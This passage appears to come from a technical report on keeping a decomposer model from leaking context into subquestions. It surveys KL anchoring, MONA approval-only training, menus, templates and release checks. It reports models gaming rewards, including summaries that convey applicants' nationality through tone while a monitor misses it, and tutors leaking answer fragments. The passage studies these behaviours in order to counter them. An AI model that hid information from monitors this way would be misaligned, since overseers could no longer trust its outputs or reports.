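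A comparable test for decomposers, proposed here without experimental evidence, would score a subanswer by how useful it is for answering a second parent question. Researchers would pair parent questions that share a step and show the decomposer only the first. A fixed model would then answer the second using the executor's subanswer and a clean version of the subquestion. The decomposer's reward would depend on that answer.

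For example, the first parent question could be whether the present Tay Rail Bridge opened before the Brooklyn Bridge of 1883, and the second whether it opened more than four years before the Forth Bridge of 1890. Suppose the decomposer includes the first question and its answer, "no", in the subquestion. An executor without the date could then output any year after 1883, such as 1885, and the first answer would be right. But 1885 gives the wrong answer to the second question, because the bridge opened in 1887. The reward therefore no longer encourages a leak that only helps the executor match the first parent question's answer.

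A decomposer could still state the right year in a subquestion, since 1887 works equally well for both questions. Harmless background wouldn't be penalized either, and Eduardo suggests that a decomposer might keep including it for that reason, so the test would still need a gate against surplus context. Developers would also have to find enough suitable pairs and check that the decomposer didn't respond by asking for everything about a bridge.

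### Keeping the decomposer close to a reference

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) gives a theoretical reason not to rely on a better reward formula alone. If a system can adopt any behaviour, then outside trivial cases some change in behaviour will raise the written reward and lower the reward its designers intended. The paper concludes that designers must limit either the available behaviours or the amount of optimisation.

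A common way to limit optimisation is to charge the trained model for drifting from an earlier one. *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance* (2025) states the standard objective:

average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ reference model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(p/q) over the trained model's outputs, where p is the trained model's probability for an output and q is the reference model's. A larger weight β penalizes the trained model more for moving away from the reference model.

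This penalty is small for behavior that the reference decomposer already shows occasionally. Suppose the reference copies the parent question into its subquestions in 5% of attempts. A trained decomposer that always copies, but words its copies just as the reference does, is 20 times as likely as the reference to produce each of those outputs. Its divergence from the reference is log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, for the whole set of subquestions, however long the copied text is.

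The best policy under this objective multiplies the reference's probability for each output by exp(reward/β), then rescales so that the total is 1. If copying adds 0.217 to the success rate, it becomes this common:

| β | Attempts that copy the parent question |
|---|---|
| Reference decomposer | 5% |
| 1 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 7.5% |
| 0.1 | 32% |
| 0.04 | 92% |

(These figures leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which makes the reward stronger relative to the KL term.)

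A high β limits the copying, but it limits useful changes in the same way. If the reference includes the word "present" in 5% of its questions about the Tay bridge, and the word also adds 0.217 to the success rate, it spreads exactly as fast as copying does. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) makes the general objection that distance from the initial model isn't directly connected to how dangerous an action is or how hard it is to supervise.

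An experiment in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) shows this drawback in a single model that could exploit a faulty grader. Without any restraint, reinforcement learning led the model to exploit the grader in up to 49.8% of cases. A strong KL term reduced the rate to zero but also removed most of the benefit of training, leaving accuracy within 3 points of the untrained model's.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent training omits the anchoring term, and Macina and colleagues also switched it off. A developer therefore can't assume that a standard training recipe includes it.

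A more basic worry concerns references that learned by imitation, as language models do. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove that a KL limit becomes unreliable for a sufficiently advanced agent if the reference predicts what a trusted person would do. Such a model is never certain, so it gives some probability to things the person would never do. They also fine-tuned a language model and found signs that the theory matters in practice, although they considered the systems of the time too weak to show the predicted failure exactly.

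Developers can instead keep training the decomposer on approved examples while it learns from outcomes, as Zenkner and colleagues did with annotated subgoals. This supervised term measures divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference to the trained model, so it rises without limit as clean wording disappears. If 95% of the reference's attempts are clean, the divergence is about 6 bits when the trained decomposer's clean share falls to 1%, and about 9 bits at 0.1%. But it is only 0.7 bits when half of its attempts copy the parent question, so the term mainly keeps clean wording from disappearing. Using only clean examples would avoid training the decomposer on the 5% of the reference's attempts that are copies.

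The choice of reference model can matter more than the direction in which distance from it is measured. An ordinary reference model has the parent question in its input, so it can easily copy that question. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, made the comparison with a model that did not have the information that might leak.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter teacher to write explanations from which a student model could learn. The teacher received both a problem and its solution. Its reward rose when an explanation made the solution more probable to the student, and fell when the student would have found the explanation's words unlikely:

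reward = student's log-probability of the solution − λ × KL(teacher given problem and solution ‖ student given problem alone)

The divergence covers the words of the explanation, and λ was 3. A teacher that jumps straight to the solution has to write words that the student couldn't have expected from the problem, which lowers the teacher's reward.

When Cetin and colleagues removed the second term, the teacher repeated the solution. Students trained on its explanations averaged 34.1% on three tests of mathematics and science, down from 39.2% before training. With the full reward, students averaged 49.5%. As in the tutoring experiments, the student already had the problem, so these results are about leaked solutions, not copied questions.

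An equivalent term for decomposers would compare the decomposer's wording with that of a blind model, which has seen only a clean version of the subquestion. Averaged over parent questions that share the step, this penalty is at least as large as the surplus information defined earlier, in bits. It would also discourage copying much more strongly. If the blind model gave each token of a 25-token parent question a probability of 1/8, the penalty for a copy would be 75 bits instead of 4.3. The penalty for a short hint would still be small, and leaking a yes-or-no answer might add only a bit or so.

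Cetin and colleagues' formula also adds a little weight to the most surprising word. When they dropped this adjustment and a similar one for the solution, the teacher wrote far longer explanations full of repetition, because the extra words lowered the average surprise. Developers who penalize a decomposer for surprising words should therefore sum the penalty over the whole subquestion instead of averaging it, or padding could hide a hint.

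*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes penalizing a policy for leading to different situations than a reference policy does, rather than for choosing different actions. For a decomposer, this could mean keeping the share of executors that receive the parent question near the reference's 5%. Developers would still need a reliable detector to measure that share.

### Training the decomposer on approval

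All of these methods leave the decomposer with some reward for final answers. Farquhar and colleagues' own method, MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval), withholds it. The training signal for each step combines the step's immediate reward with an overseer's opinion of how useful the step will be, and excludes what happens afterwards.

In isolated question answering, an approver would read the parent question and the proposed subquestions before any executor ran. The decomposer's reward would depend only on the approver's judgment, and only the executors would be trained on results. An unnecessary hint that improved the final answer would then increase the decomposer's reward only if the approver also approved of it.

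One of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments closely resembles isolation. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, reads an invented loan application and summarises the relevant facts. The same model then accepts or rejects the application using only the summary. A monitor penalises any direct or indirect reference to nationality in the summary.

The researchers built the data so that leakage would increase the reward. The correct decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones, and it matched the applicants' finances only 70% of the time. The reward was 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so the best possible average without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

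Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored well above 0.4, and the monitor almost never flagged a problem. Performance collapsed when the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, which shows that nationality was driving the decisions. The summaries conveyed nationality through their tone. In one example, the model described the same income and expenses neutrally for a Welsh woman and as an "extremely low margin" for an English one.

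With MONA, the model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality had no effect. Both versions used the same rewards and monitor, and differed only in whether the reward for the decision also trained the summary.

The researchers once reversed the monitor's reward by accident, so the model scored higher for mentioning nationality. The model trained in the ordinary way still hid nationality. They think this model already tended to avoid mentioning it before training, and that this shaped which strategies it tried. The monitor therefore probably didn't train the model to hide anything. But the monitor's near-perfect scores also didn't show whether the information was getting through.

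The result is relevant to decomposers because the second step depended entirely on the first step's output, and cutting off the outcome reward stopped a leak that the monitor couldn't detect. Unlike a decomposer, though, a summary writer sends one message to one known recipient.

### What approval-only training gives up

In the loan task, MONA reached only 0.4 out of a maximum score of 1, a loss the researchers intended. A decomposer trained with MONA would also lose improvements that nobody objects to. An approver who doesn't know about the first Tay bridge would accept a question that leaves out "present", and the decomposer wouldn't learn from the wrong answers that followed. People could study those failures and give the approver better instructions, but that is slower than using outcome reward to teach the decomposer to include the word.

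Farquhar and colleagues suggest MONA for cases where even rare disguised failures are unacceptable and the monitor can't be trusted to find them. Isolation that is meant to produce independent evidence could be such a case. They don't recommend MONA for ordinary use in current systems.

A person also can't read and approve every subquestion in a large training run. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested approvers trained on examples. The task was a small grid game in which an agent should push one box into a hole but can earn more reward by blocking a camera and pushing in two.

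In Farquhar and colleagues' published results for the game, an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning cheated 91.5% of the time. With exact approval, it never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath's best learned approver also prevented all cheating, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9% of the time and mostly failed to do anything useful. Most of that gap may come from training time, since Heath's agent had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how well a learned approver would work with enough training.

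Under approval-only training, a decomposer can still mislead its approver within a single subquestion, for instance by presenting a hint as needed context. An approver may also prefer more detailed wording because it seems clearer, so its instructions must include rejecting surplus context.

### How outcome pressure can return

Basing approval on results reintroduces the outcome reward. Farquhar and colleagues tried replacing their approver's opinion with a test in which a frozen model read each summary and made the loan decision, and the summary was approved if that decision was right. The summary writer again learned to convey nationality through tone, this time in a way the frozen model recognized without any training.

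The same would happen to a decomposer if its approver ran the executors first and approved whatever worked. An approver trained to predict final success would cause similar trouble, since it could learn that hints help. Even a more capable forecaster carries this risk. Farquhar and colleagues imagine a prediction market on the loan decisions, where traders notice the hidden nationality and bet on success without telling anyone why.

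Feedback from executors, such as the requests for more context in *Proactive Agentic Orchestration*, can also reflect outcomes. To keep outcomes from influencing its decision, the approver has to judge the wording of the subquestions before it sees any subanswers.

Sharing weights could also lead to leakage. If one model is both decomposer and executor, training it on results as an executor also changes how it writes subquestions. The loan model shared its weights between the two steps and still didn't leak under MONA, which is reassuring, but that task had only two steps.

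Developers can also reintroduce the pressure to leak by choosing which model to keep based on final accuracy. Suppose 10% of approval-only training runs produce a decomposer that leaks, and that leaking always gives higher final accuracy. A developer who trains one model has a 10% chance of getting one that leaks, but a developer who trains ten and keeps the most accurate has about a 65% chance, since only one of the ten needs to leak. Choosing prompts, approver instructions or training checkpoints by final accuracy has the same effect.

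The developer still has to consider final accuracy, or they might keep a decomposer that doesn't leak context but is useless. It is safer to first discard the models that fail leakage tests not used in training, and only then compare the accuracy of the rest.

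## Restricting what a subquestion can say

Developers can also restrict what a decomposer sends to its executors by placing software between them that passes on only certain messages. Changes to training affect what the decomposer tends to write, but a strict limit of this kind holds whatever it has learned.

### Small messages as a safety measure

In the late 2010s Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed building a capable and trustworthy system out of many copies of one worker, either a person or a model trained to imitate one. Some inputs, such as a misleading argument or a threat, might make a worker stop cooperating, and Christiano called these attacks. Under what became known as low-bandwidth oversight, each worker sees only messages from a set small enough for people to search for attacks.

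Christiano felt fairly safe relying on 10⁸ possible messages and pretty unsafe with 10³⁰. These are about 27 and 100 bits, or very roughly 10 and 38 words of ordinary English. By Christiano's estimate, a person writing a test message every 30 seconds would produce about 200,000 a year, so 10⁸ would take one person about 500 years. A large team could produce that many, though it would be expensive, but could not feasibly produce 10³⁰.

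Real problems are longer than 10 words, so Christiano proposed meta-execution, in which a message consists of a little text plus pointers to other messages. A worker can follow a pointer, send a message to another worker, or reply. One worker might see only "the sentence with list of words [x]", where [x] is a pointer, and ask others about single words. In principle, the workers can process a sentence that none of them has read. To isolate an executor, the software would also have to control which pointers it can open, since one of them could lead to the parent question.

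The argument needs subquestions to be simpler than their parents, and context leakage would prevent this. Christiano counted a question as simple if it is likely to come up when someone picks questions at random, including subquestions of other questions. A subquestion that could have come from many parents comes up more often. If each parent has 16 subquestions, a reader of one subquestion shouldn't be able to give any parent a probability above 1/32, so the subquestion has to leave out about 5 bits of information about its parent. A subquestion that contains the whole parent question fails this requirement because it leaves out nothing. Christiano expected a better definition of simplicity to replace this one, and later concluded that meta-execution couldn't provide the hoped-for security on its own.

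### Tasks that don't split finely

Wei Dai's objection in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* starts from translation. Translators have knowledge that they can't write down as rules and can use only when they read a whole sentence, so it is lost if each worker sees just a few words. A worker with a shallow grasp of a language also often fails to notice that a phrase is ambiguous, and takes it too literally instead of asking for help. The missing "present" in the Tay bridge question is a mild case of this.

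Christiano accepted that workers would lose some abilities and hoped the system could recover them from outside sources, such as a dictionary or a human translator. Wei Dai replied that learning from outsiders in large pieces would expose the system to attacks again, while learning in small pieces would lose the same knowledge. A commenter in the same discussion was unsure whether workers could be given enough information to be competent but little enough to be safe.

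In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Eliezer Yudkowsky asked how workers who each live for one day, long enough to learn algebra, could invent Hessian-free optimisation. This technique for training neural networks has no everyday analogy. Yudkowsky thought the workers could do it only by operating a larger program that none of them understood, in which case their good intentions wouldn't control what the program did. Christiano saw this as a disagreement about how far thinking can be divided up, and wanted to settle it with experiments on simple tasks.

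Some long tasks do divide into very small steps. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. A new model instance made each move. It received the position of the disks, the previous move and a fixed prompt explaining the strategy.

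There are 3²⁰ ways to assign the disks to pegs, so specifying one takes about 32 bits, and the previous move adds at most 7. The part of the message that changed therefore carried less than 40 bits, which is towards the lower end of Christiano's range.

Separate small steps also allow voting on each step. Meyerson and colleagues sampled answers for each move until one was three votes ahead of any other, discarding answers that were badly formatted or too long, and their system completed the whole puzzle without a mistake. With an error rate p per answer and a single competing wrong answer, the wrong answer wins with odds of (p / (1 − p))³. If p is 1 in 1,000, those odds are about one in a billion per move, which gives a 0.1% chance of any mistake in the whole puzzle.

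But no decomposer wrote these subquestions. Meyerson and colleagues took the steps as given and supplied the strategy, so they left open how to find a good way to split a task. The experiment shows that a narrow channel is enough once someone knows exactly what each step needs. This falls well short of answering Wei Dai or Yudkowsky, whose examples are tasks where nobody knows this.

### How much fits through

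If a system allows only a fixed number of different messages, no message can convey more than the logarithm of that number.

| What the decomposer may send | Calculation | Most it can convey |
|---|---|---|
| One of 64 permitted questions | log₂ 64 | 6 bits |
| "In what year did [bridge] open?" with a list of 1,000 bridges | log₂ 1,000 | about 10 bits |
| Any 40 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 | 40 × log₂ 50,000 | about 624 bits |

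These figures are upper limits, and they include the context a subquestion needs. Only a tiny share of possible 40-token strings are readable English, so real subquestions carry far less than 624 bits. Even so, 40 tokens can hold both the Tay bridge parent question, including the asker's guess (about 23 tokens), and the clean subquestion (about 14).

The ceiling applies to each message. An executor that answers ten questions from the menu of 64 could receive up to 60 bits, so a designer who relies on a small menu should start a fresh executor for each question.

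Even a small menu can leak a one-bit answer. If it contains both "In what year did the bridge open?" and "When did the bridge open?", the decomposer could use its choice between them to signal that answer to an executor trained alongside it. Menus therefore shouldn't offer two wordings of the same question.

### Menus and templates

With a fixed menu, the decomposer reads the parent question and outputs only the number of an entry. The software then sends that entry's text to the executor. This stops the background sentence, the hint about 1883 and the full copy, since none of them is on the menu. The decomposer can still choose questions whose answers favour the asker's guess.

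The drawback is that someone has to foresee every question. If the menu's author didn't know about the first Tay bridge, the entry lacks the word "present" and the decomposer can't add it. A menu also can't cover anything learned only partway through a task. Security researchers have met a similar problem with agents that commit to a plan before reading any untrusted text. According to *Twin Agent* (2026), such designs are less suited to long tasks like software engineering, where an agent must keep revising its plan as results come in.

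Templates allow more variety. The decomposer picks a sentence with gaps and fills each gap with a value of the right type. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) applies this idea to messages between two agents. One agent reads untrusted documents, which may contain hidden instructions, and the other can take important actions. The first agent may pass on only types of data that the application's designer has approved, such as an integer or a choice from a predefined list. The purpose is security, and the messages travel from the less trusted agent to the more trusted one, but the same software could restrict a decomposer.

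In the bridge example, the template "In what year did [bridge] open?" stops all three kinds of surplus. Adding a gap for a date range would allow the hint again. A gap for an integer of unlimited size would allow any content, since about 110 digits can encode the 23 tokens of the parent question. An untrained executor couldn't decode such a number, but limiting the integer's range has no downside and removes the possibility.

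The list of values has to distinguish the two Tay rail bridges, but doing so by their opening years would give the executor the answer. Labelling them "first" and "present" avoids this.

When a gap needs an earlier answer, the software can copy it in, instead of leaving this to the decomposer, as Radhakrishnan and colleagues did. The decomposer would then choose only "Who is the wife of [answer 1]?"

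A rigid format can exclude a whole type of message. In Ought's film-review experiment, the human experts had to make their rebuttals out of quotations. Under one way of scoring, the method wrongly accepted nine false claims, and in eight of those cases the judges had overlooked that key evidence was missing. It is hard to point out that something is absent by quoting, so Ought proposed letting the experts also write rebuttals in their own words.

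### Length caps

A length cap still admits the decomposer's own wording if it is short enough. For short parent questions the cap does very little, as the calculation above shows. A tighter cap can even exclude a clean question while admitting one that contains a hint. The clean question, "In what year did the present Tay Rail Bridge in Scotland open?", has 12 words. "What year before 1883 did the Tay Rail Bridge open?" has 10, and it includes the hint while leaving out "present". Any cap that admits the clean question therefore also admits this one, and a cap of 10 or 11 words admits only this one.

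Length caps are more useful when the parent question is long, for example when it contains a whole contract or case history, because they stop the decomposer from copying all of it into a subquestion. They can also cut out context that the subquestion needs. In Ought's experiment, quotations were about 200 characters long. Some were misleading, but a slightly longer quotation of perhaps 300 characters would have corrected them. For other misleading quotations, the relevant facts were spread across a review of about 5,000 characters, so no reasonable cap would have been long enough.

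### Blind rewriting as a safeguard

A blind rewriter can also stay in the system permanently, so that executors receive only its plainer wording. It would probably drop the statement that the date is for a comparison. But as in the blind-rewriting test, it might keep the hint or delete a needed word such as "present".

A rewriter that receives a full copy of the parent question is no longer blind to it. It may still write a clean question, but it could also add a hint of its own. Developers should therefore stop oversized messages before they reach the rewriter. They also shouldn't train the rewriter on final answers, because that would put it under the same pressure to leak context as the decomposer.

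Unlike a menu, a rewriter gives no guarantee. It is a language model, and a decomposer can learn which phrases it preserves.

### Checking each message before release

A release check lets the decomposer write anything, but holds back each subquestion until it passes. Unlike a blind rewriter, the check can read the parent question, so it could detect that 1883 relates to the other bridge. If a subquestion fails, the executor receives a fallback, such as a question built from a template.

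Kadir (2026), in *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors*, built and tested such a system for LLM tutors, which also have to help someone without giving too much away. Software first assigns the tutor one of five levels of disclosure for its next reply. At the lowest, the tutor may only prompt the student to take the next step. At the others, it may point to a subgoal, state a concept, name a procedure, or give a worked answer. A worked answer needs authorisation for that particular problem from a trusted record, such as an instructor's.

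The tutor then writes a reply, and fixed rules check it for the answer, other revealing numbers, equations and decisive steps. A stricter mode adds a second model, the verifier, which reads the conversation and the reference solution. If the rules or the verifier flag the reply, or the verifier fails, the student gets a standard reply written for that level of disclosure.

In the first experiment, Kadir applied different versions of the check to the same 599 replies from Gemini 3.5. Three model judges rated each reply for leaks and helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 2.

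| Version | Replies replaced | Most judges saw a leak | At least one judge saw a leak | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 | 181 | 392 | 1.92 |
| Fixed rules plus verifier | 505 | 14 | 248 | 1.38 |
| Strict check | 581 | 0 | 237 | 1.30 |

The strict check removed every leak that most judges agreed on, but it discarded 97% of what the tutor wrote, so students would mostly have read standard replies. The fixed rules without the verifier left 11 such leaks, so adding the verifier brought no reliable benefit here. A much simpler system that always used a standard reply pointing to a subgoal also had no leaks by majority, only 54 flagged by at least one judge, and slightly higher helpfulness than the strict check. This suggests comparing any elaborate check for a decomposer with a plain template before adopting it.

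The second experiment used 40 new problems and 480 attempts to extract answers, in 12 styles of attack. By majority vote, the judges found leaks in 42 conversations before the check and 8 after it. Seven of those 8 had also leaked before the check, and the other leaked only after a fallback replaced the tutor's reply. Half of the 8 came from interval bisection, which narrows down a number by repeatedly halving the range where it could lie. Each reply in such an exchange can reveal very little, which is another reason to judge everything one executor receives together.

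Kadir's tests of the rules themselves are more worrying. An early version of the rules caught 40% of the leaks in 200 example messages. A version revised to fit those examples caught all of their leaks, but it caught none in 200 new messages with disguised answers. The verifier caught 83% of the leaks in the new messages.

People also found many more leaks than the model judges did. Three human raters assessed 240 outputs, half of them from before the check. A majority of the raters saw leaks in 32 of 117 unchecked outputs and 16 of 119 checked ones. The model judges had flagged only about a tenth of these. A count of zero from the model judges is therefore poor evidence that nothing leaked, but the human ratings do support the conclusion that the check roughly halved leakage.

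A similar check for the first Tay bridge subquestion could allow the bridge's name, its location and the word "present", and forbid other bridges, dates and opinions. All three unwanted versions would fail. But "It was probably shortly before the famous collapse" contains no date and names no other bridge, yet it would steer an executor to 1878. If the check's author hadn't thought to allow "present", the check could also reject the clean question and send a fallback without that word.

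### Filtering during training or only afterwards

Kadir's check ran only when the tutor was in use, and no one trained the tutor to get past it. The same was true of a filter that the researcher Daniel Ziegler described in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022). Ziegler's team left a text generator unchanged and drew samples from it until a classifier accepted one.

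Resampling works well if the generator often produces acceptable text. If a decomposer leaks every time and the check independently misses one leak in ten, a leak has a 41% chance of getting through within five tries, and with unlimited tries one is certain to get through. A system for subquestions should therefore allow only a few attempts before it uses the fallback.

If the filter is in place during training, the decomposer can also learn from it. In the earlier example with three subquestions, clean wording succeeded 51.2% of the time and wording with surplus context 72.9%. Suppose a check stops 90% of attempts that state answers openly and 10% of those that use subtle hints. The outcome reward then depends on what happens to a blocked attempt:

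| Wording | Blocked attempt continues with clean wording | Blocked attempt scores 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.512 | 0.512 |
| Open answers | 0.534 | 0.073 |
| Subtle hints | 0.707 | 0.656 |

When a blocked subquestion has a good fallback, the decomposer loses nothing by trying to leak, because the worst it can get is the reward for clean wording. Scoring blocked attempts as failures deters it from stating answers openly, but subtle hints still earn the most, as they did under a leakage penalty. No experiment has yet trained a decomposer against such a check, but the tutors that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained with low penalties sometimes switched to giving fragments of the answer, which is the same kind of adaptation.

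Adding the filter only after training avoids this, but the decomposer may by then depend on surplus context and do badly without it. It also won't have learned to use the permitted messages well. The better choice depends on the kind of limit. Menus and templates should be used during training, since practice can't increase the maximum amount of information they let through, and the decomposer can learn to pick the "present" entry. If developers train with a rewriter or a model-based check, they should test the finished decomposer with another one that was not used in training, preferably one that works differently.

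### Choosing a limit

A designer can try several limits on the same problems and plot final accuracy against the surplus information per subquestion. Where a limit will be in place during training, each point on the plot needs a decomposer trained under it. These figures are invented:

| Limit | Final accuracy | Surplus per subquestion |
|---|---|---|
| Menu | 52% | 0 bits |
| Template | 64% | 0.2 bits |
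| Blind rewriter | 66% | 0.9 bits |
| Release check | 65% | 1.3 bits |
| Cap of 40 tokens | 70% | 2.5 bits |
| None | 71% | 2.6 bits |

The rewriter beats the release check on both measures, so the designer can drop the check. Moving from the menu to the template gains 12 points and adds very little surplus, which suggests that the menu was keeping out needed context. Gaining another 2 points adds 0.7 bits of surplus, and with 300 test problems a 2-point difference could easily be chance. If people want to use the subanswers as evidence, the template looks best. If they only want correct final answers, there is little reason to have a limit.

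The designer should plot information about the answer separately, because loosening a limit isn't worthwhile if accuracy rises only when answers get through.

A single limit for every subquestion will be too strict for some and too loose for others. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) describes a way to set the limit case by case. The paper studies users' prompts to chatbots, where the aim is to hide personal details. The software can keep each detail, replace it with something vaguer ("a city in the U.S." for "New York"), or remove it. It first identifies the details that must stay unchanged for the reply to be good enough. It then tries the remaining versions of the prompt, from least to most revealing, until the reply is good enough. For questions with a single right answer, this meant the model had to be right five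 times out of five.

For subquestions, the search would start from a bare template and add context only after the executor had failed without it. A right answer can't be the only test of success, because a hint also helps an executor get the right answer, so the search would sometimes restore the hint. Overseers should first list the kinds of context that are allowed, such as names, places and units, and have the software search only among those. The decomposer shouldn't be able to get an exception by claiming that a step needs more. In the equivalent case, Kadir's system accepted all 20 requests for an answer that were backed by a trusted record and rejected all 20 that relied on the user's word.

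Zhou and colleagues found that models are bad at predicting what context a step needs, though asking them to predict it would be quicker than searching. The models tended to make details vaguer when they could have removed them, so they shared too much.

The right limit also depends on the executor. On everyday prompts, GPT-5 still gave good replies with 85.7% of the personal details removed and another 8.6% made vaguer. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, the search could remove only 19.3% and had to keep 69.7% unchanged. Developers who switch to stronger executors should run the search again, because the new executors may not need all the context the old ones did.
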